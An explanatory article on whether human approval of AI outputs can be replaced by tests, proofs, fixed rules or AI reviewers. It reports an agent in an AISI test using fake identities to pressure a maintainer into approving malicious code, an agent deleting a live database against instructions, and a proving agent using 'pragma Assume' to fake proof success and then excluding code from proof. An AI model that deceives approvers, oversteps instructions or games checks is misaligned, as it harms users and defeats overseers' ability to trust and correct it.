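# Replacing human approval of AI outputs with preset correctness criteria

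## What human approval does in an AI workflow, and what could replace it

An approval gate is a point in a workflow where work stops until a person accepts or refuses an AI system's output or planned action. For example, a radiologist checks a scan report that a model drafted, a benefits officer confirms a fraud finding before the agency acts on it, or a programmer reviews a change to a company's software before accepting it. The alternative is a preset criterion, which someone states before the work starts and a machine then uses to pass or fail each output. The choice is most pressing in software, because AI now generates code faster than people can review it, as Lahiri observes in *Intent Formalization* (2026).

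### Two gates in one bug fix

Suppose an online shop shows customers the wrong delivery date, and a developer asks Claude Code to fix the bug. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands on the developer's machine. In Manual mode, it can run a built-in list of read-only commands without a prompt, so it searches the code freely. It finds the faulty function and, with the developer's permission, edits it. It then has to stop and ask before running the project's tests. The example prompt in Anthropic's documentation shows the command `npm test`, a short description ("Run the test suite") and four answers. The developer can allow the command once, allow it and every later command that starts the same way, allow it and let a second model make further decisions like this one, or refuse.

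After the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the team's shared code, shown as a list of lines added and removed (a diff). A colleague must read and approve the diff before the developer can merge the change into the product.

The stop before `npm test` is a permission gate, which protects the developer's machine, data and passwords from a step whose result nobody has seen yet. The stop before the merge is an acceptance gate, which protects the shop's customers from mistakes in the finished work, which the reviewer has in full but may not understand. An agent can run only harmless commands and still get the date wrong, or write a correct date function and wipe a folder in the same session.

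One approval can also depend on another. On GitHub, a site where teams store and review code, a pull request from the company's Copilot agent by default doesn't start any automated workflows until a person clicks "Approve and run workflows". GitHub says this is because those workflows can have access to secrets. So a reviewer who wants test results before accepting the change must first approve running the tests.

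Both gates can already run without a person. In March 2026, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* announced a setting that lets those workflows run without human approval. Six months later, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that Copilot's approval counts toward the number a project requires if an administrator turns the feature on. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode by default, but Anthropic tells users not to treat auto mode "as a replacement for review on sensitive operations".

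The phrase "human in the loop" combines two properties that *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) separates: whether a mechanism requires a check before work proceeds, and whether a person performs it. When Copilot approves a pull request under a rule that requires one approval, the check is still required, but a person no longer performs it. A manager who may choose to look over yesterday's merges is a human checker, but the check is optional. Most proposals to drop human approval keep the required check and change who or what performs it.

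### Four jobs

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, complain that policymakers rarely say why they put a person into an automated process. They list nine possible reasons, including correcting mistakes, bearing liability, slowing the process down and preserving jobs, and stress that some have nothing to do with accuracy. In the bug fix, approval serves four purposes.

The obvious one is catching errors. The colleague spots that the new function adds the delivery time twice.

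Human reviewers also supply intent that nobody wrote down. Say the agent's fix skips Sundays, as the old code did, and every test passes. The colleague knows that the warehouse began Sunday deliveries last month, but the bug report, code and tests don't mention it, so the fix is correct by any written standard. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates the risk of a treatment. It may assume that the patient can have a blood transfusion, which is reasonable for most patients but not for a Jehovah's Witness. According to the O'Reilly essay *The Right Amount of Spec for Agentic Development*, teams have long discovered their requirements through people, such as a reviewer who noticed an edge case or a senior engineer who kept half the requirements in his head and passed them on over many meetings. A Claude Code user can also supply intent at a permission prompt by refusing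 a command and typing a reason, which the agent uses as it continues.

Approval also gives a change the organisation's authorisation. An organisation decides who may change its product, and those people use that power by approving changes, so approval matters even when the reviewer finds nothing wrong. SLSA's *Source*, part of an industry standard for software supply chain security, requires at its top level that two "trusted persons" agree to every change on a protected branch (a version of the code that special rules guard). This makes it harder for one insider to slip in a harmful change. *Source* defines a trusted person as a human, though an organisation may grant a "trusted robot" a standing exception.

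Auditors also rely on human approval. SOC 2, an audit that software firms use to show clients how they protect data, expects a company to authorise and approve its changes in a controlled way, and a colleague's approval on GitHub can serve as evidence. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, points out that this evidence is limited because it records an account, a revision, a state and a time, but not who decided. A signature can matter more than how carefully the signer read the document. In *A-SAW* (2026), a workflow in which agents draft software architecture documents, signing the draft transfers responsibility to the practitioner.

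Approval also keeps people informed about the system. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird count knowledge transfer and team awareness among the benefits of review, alongside finding defects. A colleague who has read fifty changes to the delivery code knows where to look when it breaks. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that reviewers who receive ready-made risk reports from an AI may stop reading the code.

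A preset criterion can do one of the jobs of human approval without doing the others. A passing test suite rules out some errors, but it doesn't cover requirements left out of the tests, such as Sunday deliveries, and it doesn't authorise the change or show anyone how the code works. A manager who clicks "approve" without reading authorises the change but does none of the other jobs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) counts approval fatigue, the tendency to approve without reading after repeated prompts, among the reasons oversight fails. Whether tests can replace review therefore depends on which job is meant.

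### Specifications, checkers and their mistakes

A specification is a written statement of the conditions an output must meet, and it is formal if a machine can check it. A checker is a person, a program or another model that applies the specification to an output. For example, "The delivery date is never earlier than the order date" is a specification, and a program that tests two hundred past orders against it is a checker.

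A specification is sound if it accepts every correct output and complete if it rejects every wrong one. The delivery rule above is sound but badly incomplete, since a function that always answers "one year from now" satisfies it. Lahiri uses the terms this way, as does *SpecRL* (2026), which judges specifications against an existing program. Usage varies, though, and *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) calls a formula sound when it admits only what the user intended, which is close to what "complete" means here.

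A checker's miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, and its false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. If an agent produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, a checker with a miss rate of 25% and a false alarm rate of 5% would accept 5 wrong outputs and reject 49 correct ones.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 931 | 49 | 980 |
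| Wrong outputs | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 936 | 64 | 1,000 |

The checker cuts the share of wrong outputs among those that go through from 2% to about 0.5%. But it also sends back 64 outputs, and 49 of those, about three in four, are fine. Whoever handles the rejections may well start approving them without checking after seeing so many false alarms.

A single accuracy figure shows none of this. The checker in the table gives the right verdict 946 times in 1,000, while a checker that accepts everything is right 980 times but misses every error.

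Some of these mistakes come from the specification rather than the checker. Even a checker that applies its specification faithfully will accept wrong outputs if the specification is incomplete and reject correct ones if it is unsound. Human reviewers also miss errors and raise false alarms, so a fair comparison needs both error rates for the person and the machine.

### What could stand in the approver's place

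The possible replacements for human approval differ in how much they cover and in what people must prepare beforehand. A proof is a mathematical argument, checkable by another program, that a program meets its specification on every possible input. Fixed rules determine the decision in each case from written conditions, and someone can follow that decision afterwards using a trace-back, a record that links each part of an output to the rule, requirement or source that justifies it. Tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They take few resources to run, and an example control from SLSA allows only revisions with passing tests onto a branch, but passing tests doesn't guarantee that the code works on inputs nobody tried. An AI reviewer is a model that judges another model's output or proposed action, as Copilot's reviewer and Claude Code's classifier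 do. In sampling after release, someone inspects a random share of the released outputs to estimate how many are wrong.

### Moving the person instead of removing the gate

The bug fix includes a small switch from approvals to criteria. When the developer answers "yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule, `npm test *`, and applies it in later sessions on the same project. The developer has approved a criterion for commands of that kind and no longer has to approve each one.

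In *How to Kill the Code Review*, Jain argues that people should review specifications, constraints and acceptance criteria instead of 500-line diffs. Jain heads Aviator, which sells tools to engineering teams working with AI. O'Reilly's *Beyond Code Review* likewise places human judgement at the start, in specification, and at the end, in verification. Claude Code's plan mode is a milder form of this approach. The agent studies the code and writes a plan, and it normally cannot edit anything until the user approves the plan.

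A person still approves something in all of these schemes, but each approval covers more outputs. A colleague who misreads a diff lets in one bad change, but one who approves a bad specification lets in every output that satisfies it. Those outputs may look coherent and pass every check, which is why O'Reilly insists that the specification needs its own review. Supplying unwritten intent also gets harder, because the colleague has to think of Sunday deliveries before seeing a fix that omits them.

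The person can also check outputs after they have been accepted. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, where someone can stop or correct a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, where someone watches how the system behaves over many tasks and then retrains or redesigns it. An auditor who samples merged changes is doing systemic oversight, and can order repairs only after the faulty output has gone out. Small samples also often miss rare faults. Five of the 936 accepted outputs in the table are wrong, and an audit of 100 picked at random has about a 57% chance of finding none of them.

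Removing the gate outright means nobody approves the specification, the output or a sample. That may be sensible for some work and reckless for other work in the same project. Amazon Web Services guidance, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, sorts an agent's actions by impact and how easily they can be undone. Low-risk, reversible actions run on their own, medium-risk actions proceed with an operator informed, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) calls human code review redundant but would still keep human approval for high-risk changes, novel architecture and regulated code where a named person must bear legal accountability.

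### Where the disagreement lies

There are four competing positions on human approval of AI outputs. Mitchell and colleagues would keep people involved, arguing that neither reading outputs nor testing before deployment catches enough problems, so people must supervise agents while they run, with tools designed to keep the supervisors alert. Advocates of machine-checked proof prefer a guarantee that covers every input and doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. Advocates of fixed rules want decisions that anyone can trace back to a written condition. Monperrus and Jain differ on the details, but both would rely on automated tests and on agents that check other agents. Jain would also quickly reverse any errors that these checks miss.

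The value of human approval depends largely on how often reviewers catch AI errors. A reviewer who misses most of them is expensive to keep, and removing that reviewer lets few additional errors through. The usefulness of proof and fixed rules depends more on whether someone can define "correct" in advance, because neither can enforce an unstated requirement. For tests and AI reviewers, the harder question is whether the checks remain reliable once AI systems learn to pass them, since an agent can pass a test without fixing the bug. An organisation must also decide how much evidence it needs before dropping an approval, because an audit of 100 outputs can easily find no errors even if the system sometimes makes them. Someone must also remain accountable if an error recurs, such as wrong delivery dates, after a change that no person approved.

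## The case for keeping a person's approval

Some of the people who most want humans to supervise AI agents also harshly criticize how companies now practise approval. Mitchell and colleagues complain that today's agents tire their users with prompts and then leave them to vouch for work they can't follow. They still want a person involved, because an agent can get into situations nobody listed in advance. Supporters of this position add that people know things about purpose and context that no criterion records, and that a person is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the model.

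### Situations nobody listed

An agent that deletes the wrong files or pays the wrong account may do irreversible damage, so someone or something has to catch the mistake in time. Mitchell and colleagues argue that tests before release can't do this alone. Developers give an agent a goal instead of a list of steps so that it can handle tasks they didn't foresee, which means they can't list every sequence of actions it might take or every way a sequence might go wrong. Testing long sequences also costs far more than testing single answers, and most companies that deploy agents couldn't afford good coverage.

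Reading the finished work doesn't reveal everything the agent did, either. The diff for the delivery-date fix shows the new function, but not that the agent also uploaded a customer list. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that someone has to judge an agent's actions while it runs.

Nothing in the argument so far requires a human to do the judging. Claude Code's classifier also judges actions as the agent proposes them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, argues that the dangers of a fully automated workflow show that it needs an independent check, which could be a different model or a conventional program. The case for keeping a person's approval therefore depends on what a person can add that another model or program can't.

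### Purpose and context

Ghanem argues that no machine checker can detect that its own specification is wrong or leaves out a case. Only the people the system is for can decide what it should do, and Ghanem calls this "specification authority".

Ghanem cites an experiment in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had coding agents write 48 versions of a program from the same specification. The versions often failed together, mostly where the specification was hard or ambiguous. (Monperrus is the same researcher who calls human code review redundant.)

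This is good evidence for having a person write and clarify the specification, but weaker evidence for having one approve each output. Ghanem accepts this and says people must own the specification, answer for the system and be able to stop it, none of which requires them to approve individual actions. The best argument for having a person approve each output is that people may notice a missing requirement, such as Sunday deliveries, only when they see an output that ignores it.

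### Different mistakes

A reviewer is most useful when they are good at checking the kinds of tasks the agent often gets wrong. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks, half easy and half hard, and gets 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones wrong. It produces 100 wrong outputs, 90 of them on hard tasks. Suppose also that each of three reviewers would miss 30% of errors planted evenly across all the tasks.

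| Reviewer | Misses on easy tasks | Misses on hard tasks | Wrong outputs accepted, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak where the agent is weak | 10% | 50% | 46 |
| Equally good on both | 30% | 30% | 30 |
| Strong where the agent is weak | 50% | 10% | 14 |

The three reviewers look identical on a test with planted errors, but in use one accepts more than three times as many of the agent's errors as another. Ghanem calculates the share of outputs that are wrong but accepted as the average error rate times the average miss rate, plus the covariance of the two rates, which measures how far they rise and fall together. For the reviewer in the top row, that is 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.016 = 0.046. Ghanem proposes dividing a reviewer's miss rate on the agent's own errors by its miss rate on planted ones. A result of 1 means the agent and reviewer fail independently, and the reviewer in the top row scores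 about 1.5.

A second model with similar training may well belong in the top row. Ghanem cites Goel and colleagues, who found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. People learn from different material and in a different way, so their errors should overlap less with a model's, but there is little direct evidence for this. Ghanem points to tiny changes in an input that reliably fool a classifier but affect people only under severe time pressure, and even then much less. That finding concerns perception and may not apply to reading code or benefit files.

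A person's independence is also easy to lose. Ghanem describes a study by Perry and colleagues in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. A reviewer who reads the AI's reasoning first can take on its assumptions in the same way. Adding a second person may help less than it seems to, because people share blind spots. Knight and Leveson collected 27 programs that people had written independently and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance.

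### How overseeing wears out the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues spend most of their paper on how supervisors get worse at the job. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation. She observed in 1983 that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the system fails. A programmer who spends the day approving an agent's code gets little practice writing it. In one study the paper cites, experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

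The decline can also affect later models, because companies often train and evaluate them on users' reactions, including approval. If a tired user approves a confident summary that is easy to skim, and the company counts that approval as a success, the next model will produce more such summaries. Over time, models get better at winning approval, whether or not their work improves.

Mitchell and colleagues therefore want changes from the companies that build agents and those that use them. Developers should add deliberate friction, for example by having users write down their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, or by asking at a high-stakes step what assumption the approval rests on. They should also ask users for fewer decisions, by letting the agent act alone within set limits and then present a finished batch of related changes for review. Programs can check anything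 that doesn't require judgement.

Employers should schedule breaks, rotate reviewers and have them regularly do the underlying task without AI. They should train reviewers in the kinds of error to expect. Reviewers shouldn't benefit when the output goes through or have to meet a volume target. Employers should also measure reviewers' performance, for instance by planting errors in the agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this is workplace surveillance, and that people may start adjusting their work to score well on the measure.

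Mitchell and colleagues dispute the claim that people will adapt to agents as they learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They also dispute the claim that better training will make supervision unnecessary, because training on human preferences can't fix the problem if the preferences come from worn-out reviewers.

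The evidence for these claims is uneven. Research on aviation and other automated work goes back decades, but for AI agents Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' own accounts and on early findings, including a brain-activity study of people writing essays with a language model. Some of their proposed remedies are new. They also note that users may dislike designs that reduce their reliance on AI, which gives vendors a reason not to build such designs.

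### When an approval counts

An approval can satisfy a rule without protecting anyone. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call oversight nominal when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. Gaube and colleagues say an overseer needs the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to change it. If the overseer lacks that power, the organisation has made them responsible for harm they can't prevent.

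Ghanem turns these complaints into seven conditions, each with an indicator that an auditor could look up.

| Condition | What it requires | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The reviewer can do the task without AI and regularly practises it | Share of planted errors caught when working unaided |
| Time | The reviewer has longer than a competent person needs | Median review time against the time available; length of the queue |
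| Information | The reviewer sees the evidence, where it came from, how unsure the AI is and what limits apply | Missing fields in decision records |
| Judgement first | The reviewer records a view before seeing the AI's recommendation | Share of decisions with such a record; how often the two disagree |
| Vigilance | The reviewer meets enough errors, including planted ones, to keep checking | Share of planted errors caught over time; rejections against the AI's known error rate |
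| Independence | The reviewer and the person accountable for the system sit outside the team that builds or runs the models | Reporting lines; register of conflicts of interest |
| Authority to halt | Someone can stop the system before the harm is done | Time taken to stop it in drills |

A company can easily check a reviewer's work by counting rejections. If the company estimates that 2% of an agent's changes are wrong, and a reviewer catches half of those, the reviewer should reject about five changes in 500. The chance of rejecting none is under 1%. A reviewer who has approved 500 in a row is therefore almost certainly catching less than half of the errors, unless the agent makes fewer than the company estimates.

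Ordinary code review fails at least one condition by design, because a pull request normally opens with its author's description of the change. When the author is an agent, the reviewer reads the agent's account before forming a view. For code that handles logins or encryption, Ghanem wants the reviewer to judge the change before seeing the agent's reasons.

### Who acts on this view

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. The draft would require them never to resist correction or shutdown, to communicate in ways people can understand, and to treat any breach of the code as a failure, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), a Reuters story. Microsoft asked for public comments over six weeks and plans to train its models on the result. The 37-page draft should guide development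 from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026).

The reported provisions protect people's power to stop and correct a model, which is different from approving its outputs. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, announced that same month that Copilot's approval could count towards the number of approvals a project requires. The two policies are compatible, since a company can let a model approve code and still require the model to accept being switched off.

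Amazon's case is closer to an approval gate, but the facts are in dispute. In March 2026, the *Financial Times* obtained an internal email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, about recent outages. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, a briefing had linked a "trend of incidents" to changes made with generative AI, and junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off such changes. Fortune (2026) described the sign-off as one of the extra guardrails Treadwell planned to introduce at a weekly meeting.

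In its published correction, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and blamed a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far. According to Fortune (2026), the company explained that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune also reports the *Financial Times*'s finding that someone had deleted a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" from the briefing before the meeting.

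Even in Amazon's account, a person between the AI and the live system accepted bad advice. A senior engineer might have known that the wiki was out of date, so requiring senior engineers to sign off could help with competence. But it would also give a small group more work, which makes the condition about time harder to meet.

In the clearest recent success for human approval, which was unplanned, a maintainer of an open-source project refused to approve malicious code submitted by an AI agent. The agent had used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. This happened in July 2026, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing the agent. It was the most serious case in AISI's *Incident Report*, which counts 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs.

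AISI found no real-world harm from the incident. It had given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards for the test, so the incident is weak evidence of how often this would happen in normal use. The maintainer met several of Ghanem's conditions, having the skill to recognise the problem, the authority to refuse and no connection to the agent or its operators. But AISI warns that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, that avoiding it depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent. One refusal can't show how often approvers miss problems, and measured catch rates vary widely. The agent also treated the approver as an obstacle it could deceive, and a more convincing agent might have succeeded.

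### Whether careful review cancels the gain

Careful review takes time, and organisations usually buy AI to save time. Relins and Birks (2026) argue this in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, using policing as their example. They see no difficulty with a narrow tool that produces, say, a risk score. The officer adds context that the tool lacks and decides whether to act, without redoing the calculation.

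A language model that condenses forty witness statements into two pages is doing the analyst's own job. If it leaves out a contradiction between two witnesses, a reviewer can notice only by knowing what the statements say. That means reading all forty, unless the reviewer already knows them and so doesn't need the summary. Relins and Birks conclude that a police force can't have both the promised savings and meaningful oversight of this kind of work.

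The objection is strongest where checking an output takes about as long as producing it. This is true of summaries, because a reviewer has to read the source to find omissions. It is less true of the shop's bug fix, because a colleague can confirm that a function adds the delivery time twice without having to find the bug or write the repair.

Where checking is slow, an organisation can still choose what to check. If an analyst takes an hour to write a summary and 50 minutes to check one properly, checking every AI summary saves ten minutes on each. Checking one in twenty saves an average of more than 57 minutes per summary, but the other nineteen go out unchecked. This is tolerable only if the checked summaries include the ones that matter most.

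Supporters of approval mostly accept this and would keep approval for a few important decisions. Mitchell and colleagues want agents to use experts' attention sparingly because it is scarce. Kasneci and Kasneci would automate low-risk actions, require a person's confirmation for medium-risk ones and require independent verification for high-risk ones. This is stricter than the Amazon Web Services guidance, which lets medium-risk actions proceed while an operator is informed.

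Ghanem sorts actions by how much harm a mistake would do, how easily someone can undo it, how quickly the decision has to happen, whether an independent check exists and whether an attacker could influence the inputs. A person would approve changes to login or encryption code, and would always decide changes to the specification. Routine code could go through on tests and review by an AI dissimilar to the one that wrote it, if the team can easily reverse the change. When a decision can't wait for a person, such as blocking an attack in progress, someone would set limits beforehand and audit a sample of the decisions afterwards.

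Reversibility matters most in this scheme, and Ghanem illustrates why with a 2025 trial of a coding platform. The agent deleted a live database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing, and the company recovered the data from a snapshot. Ghanem also predicts that when there are many actions to review, auditing a sample will catch more errors than asking a person to approve every one, but nobody has yet tested this directly.

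Relins and Birks doubt that anyone can identify the important decisions in advance. A summary of an incident report looks like routine paperwork, but a supervisor may rely on it when deciding whether to escalate concerns about a child. Small uses can also have a large combined effect if every officer in a force drafts reports and summarises evidence with the same model. They recommend pausing the operational use of general-purpose AI in policing, rather than dropping approval, until researchers can show how it behaves on particular police tasks.

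When an AI agent is about to delete a database or merge a change to the login code, the consequences are fairly clear at the time. The consequences of information, such as a summary, are harder to judge because they depend on who reads it later and what they use it for. Someone also has to sort the outputs before anyone reviews them, or the sorting saves no time. An organisation that keeps human approval for weighty decisions therefore needs a preset criterion for "weighty". If the criterion is too broad, reviewers get more cases than they can read, and if it is too narrow, serious decisions go through without review.

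## The case for machine-checked proof

A person who approves diffs has to make the effort to understand each one. Supporters of machine-checked proof would instead accept code from any author, including an untrusted model, if it comes with evidence of correctness that a small program can check. People would then have to trust that program and read the claim it checked, but not the code.

### Answers that come with evidence

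The idea works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee applied it to software from strangers and called the method proof-carrying code. The sender attaches a proof that the program obeys a safety rule, such as never touching memory outside its own area. The receiving computer checks the proof before it runs the program, so it doesn't matter who wrote the program or the proof. If someone tampers with the program on the way, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the rule.

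Kurt Mehlhorn and other computer scientists developed certifying algorithms, which return each answer with evidence for it, called a certificate. Suppose a program has to seat wedding guests at two tables so that no two enemies sit together, and its answer is that no such seating exists. The certificate could be three guests who are all enemies of one another. Two of them must share a table, so anyone can check the answer without knowing how the program reached it.

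Certificates are most useful for answers like this one, that no solution exists. If a program finds a solution, anyone can try it out, but if it reports that there is none, there is nothing to try. Take three conditions on x and y, each of which can be true or false:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x

Two further steps show that no choice of x and y satisfies all three:

4. x (from 1 and 2). If y is false, condition 1 requires x. If y is true, condition 2 requires x.
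5. Contradiction (from 3 and 4).

Logicians call each of these steps a resolution. It takes two conditions, one containing a variable and the other its negation, and combines them into one without that variable. Here a reader could try all four combinations of x and y, but with 100 variables there are about 10^30. The right steps may be very hard for a solver to find, but the program that checks them only has to follow the list.

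### From a contract to proof obligations

A specification for a proof often consists of preconditions, which state what must be true when a function starts, and postconditions, which state what must be true when it finishes. Suppose the online shop's function takes an order day and a number of transit days and returns a delivery day. The precondition might be that the order day falls before the year 2100 and that transit takes between 0 and 30 days. The postcondition might be that the delivery day is never earlier than the order day.

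A verifier turns the code and these conditions into proof obligations, small claims that must all hold for the code to meet its specification. One is that the sum of the two numbers is never too large for the computer to store. Another is that the sum is never less than the order day, which follows because transit days can't be negative. The verifier must also show that the rest of the program always passes the function between 0 and 30 transit days. It typically gives each obligation to a solver, which searches for an input that breaks it. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no such input exists.

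The proof covers every possible order, but the rule is incomplete because a function that adds the transit time twice also meets it. A stronger postcondition, requiring the delivery day to equal the order day plus the transit days, would rule out that function.

### Security software written by agents

In July 2026, *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) described a large collection of security software that AI agents wrote and proved. The collection includes encryption, a VPN component, the SSH protocol for remote logins, and a chat client that runs without a general-purpose operating system. The agents wrote it in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada for critical software, and a verifier called GNATprove checked the results. Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, supervised the work.

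The agent started from a published standard or a description in ordinary language. It wrote tests, preconditions and postconditions, then the code, and ran the tests and GNATprove. For every obligation that GNATprove couldn't prove, the agent received a precise error message, often with an input that broke the claim. It then had to decide whether the cause was a real bug, a missing condition or a limit of the solver, and it tried quick repairs before giving the solver more time. After each project, it added the lessons to an instruction file for the next one. The supervisor gave general direction and chose between the agent's proposals, but wrote no code or proofs.

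GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations in the collection. Of these, 5,039 belong to a data structure that a person wrote, and the other 44,241 to the agents' own code. The proofs vary greatly in how much they establish. For the SHA-2 and SHA-3 hash functions, AES encryption and a key-exchange function called X25519, they show that the code computes the intended mathematical function. For every communication protocol, and every scheme designed to resist quantum computers, they show only that the program won't fail in certain ways while running, such as by reading past the end of an array, so a program that computes the wrong key can still pass.

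Philipp estimates that supervising the agent took 20 to 40 times less human time than comparable verification by hand. The estimate comes from one module, an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, for a similar implementation and proof, while the agent needed about six hours of supervision. That is a factor of 40, which falls to about 20 when review and work on the instruction file are included. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative. A more experienced developer might have narrowed the gap, but even a factor of five would make proof practical for much more software.

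### What the proofs missed

The same FrodoKEM module contained a serious error. The agent's encoder always packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right for the scheme's smallest size but wrong for the larger ones. GNATprove had proved every obligation, because none of them concerned what the encoder should compute. The smallest size passed its official test values, and only the test values for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

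The SSH standard derives each encryption key from a list of values in a fixed order, but the agent's code swapped the second and third values. The opening handshake worked because it doesn't depend on that order, but the first encrypted message to OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation, failed. If both ends had run the agent's code, they would have derived the same wrong key and the connection would have worked.

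Timing is harder still, because even a function that always returns the right answer may leak a secret key to an attacker who measures how long it takes. Preconditions and postconditions describe values, so Philipp added tools that test whether running time depends on secret data, and required the agent's code to pass them. These tools examine particular runs, so they can miss a leak that a proof would rule out.

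The agent also bypassed the prover with `pragma Assume`, a SPARK command that makes the verifier take a statement as true. When the agent couldn't prove some obligations in an early module, it assumed them and reported success. Philipp noticed and banned the practice in the instruction file, but the agent later excluded many pieces of code from proof altogether. Exclusions couldn't be banned entirely because code that handles network connections legitimately needs them, so a person still had to look at what the agent had left unproved.

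With proof, the supervisor had to compare a specification with a published standard instead of approving every line of code, which still takes expertise but far less reading. Philipp suggests that standards bodies could reduce this work too by publishing formal specifications alongside their prose. The swapped SSH fields would then have caused a proof obligation to fail.

### What a proof asks people to trust

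The trust base of a verdict is everything that must be right for the verdict to mean what people think it means. In the SPARK project, it includes the specification, GNATprove and its solvers, and the compiler that turns proved source code into machine code. The compiler is included because a bug in it could break a program even if the program's proof is correct.

Philipp next tried to remove the need to trust solvers, in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, November 2026). Verifiers usually accept a solver's "unsatisfiable" without evidence, but solvers are large programs with bugs. Philipp found that z3, one of the most widely used solvers, answered "unsatisfiable" to a solvable question about sets. Existing certificate checkers can also fail. One called drat-trim read 010 as 8 because it treated the leading zero as marking a base-eight number, as some programming languages do. It therefore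 accepted an invalid proof that a solvable set of conditions had no solution.

The new design accepts an "unsatisfiable" result only if its certificate passes a checker that has been proved correct. Agents wrote the checkers and their proofs. Most kinds of certificate have two checkers, proved correct with different tools, so a false certificate would have to pass both. A person reviews each specification, and the system then blocks the agents that write the code from changing it. People review about 5,100 lines of specification, while the agents wrote about 132,000 lines of proofs and code.

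Philipp tested the design on Verus, which uses z3 to verify programs written in Rust. The checkers confirmed all 3,726 answers that Verus needed for 20 programs, and in a separate test they handled certificates of up to 4.6 gigabytes. The 20 programs were Philipp's own examples and the checkers themselves, so the result doesn't predict how much of other people's code the system could cover. When Philipp planted defects, the proved checkers rejected every false certificate, but the ordinary tools that guard the process had six gaps, which the agents then closed.

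| What has to be right | SPARK project | Zero-trust design |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | An agent writes it and a person reviews it | The same, with later changes blocked |
| Solver | Trusted | Not trusted; a proved checker must accept its certificate |
| Translation from code to solver questions | Trusted | The last step checked, the earlier steps trusted |
| Compiler | Trusted | Trusted |
| Code outside the proofs | Random numbers and network connections | Some programs that read input, and the code that prints the verdict |

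The work in the translation row caused the most trouble. The agents had to define what Verus's intermediate language means, and their definition failed four of six independent reviews, although the agents' own validation tool had reported full success each time. In the fourth, the reviewer built a false claim that the system passed as both validated and certified, because two parts of the system interpreted the same oddly written symbol differently. Reviews like this don't require a person, but nearly all of Philipp's agents ran on the same model, so the reviewing agents may share blind spots with the agents that wrote the definition.

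A specification can also permit something harmful. The main theorem for one checker guarantees that the checker never accepts a false certificate. A checker that secretly copied its input to an outsider would satisfy that theorem, and only someone reading the specification with this danger in mind would notice that it doesn't prohibit the copying.

### How far agents get with whole programs

Philipp chose the projects and helped when the agents got stuck. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) measured how far agents get without help. It turned 43 real software projects into tasks in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. Each task came with fixed specifications, 2,705 across all tasks, and the agent had 90 minutes per task to write the code and prove that it met all of that task's specifications.

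The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, finished 27 of the 43 projects, and Claude Opus 4.8 finished 8. Newer models have replaced both, and 90 minutes is a short time for such work, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

GPT-5.5 proved 87% of the individual specifications, but the ones it missed were often about the program as a whole. In one project, a savings contract on a blockchain, every agent proved the same 17 specifications and failed to prove the same 6. The 17 each concern a single action, for example that a deposit of a negative amount fails, while the 6 concern every state the contract could reach, such as whether its own record of its balance always matches the blockchain's. Proving those 6 requires finding a fact that stays true after every possible action, and the agents didn't find one.

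Agents can also meet a specification in a way nobody wants. One task was to match workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. A well-known method does this quickly but is hard to reason about. The specifications didn't mention speed, and three of the agent configurations instead wrote a program that tries every possible matching. That program is correct and much easier to prove correct, but with 20 workers it would have to try about 2.4 quintillion combinations.

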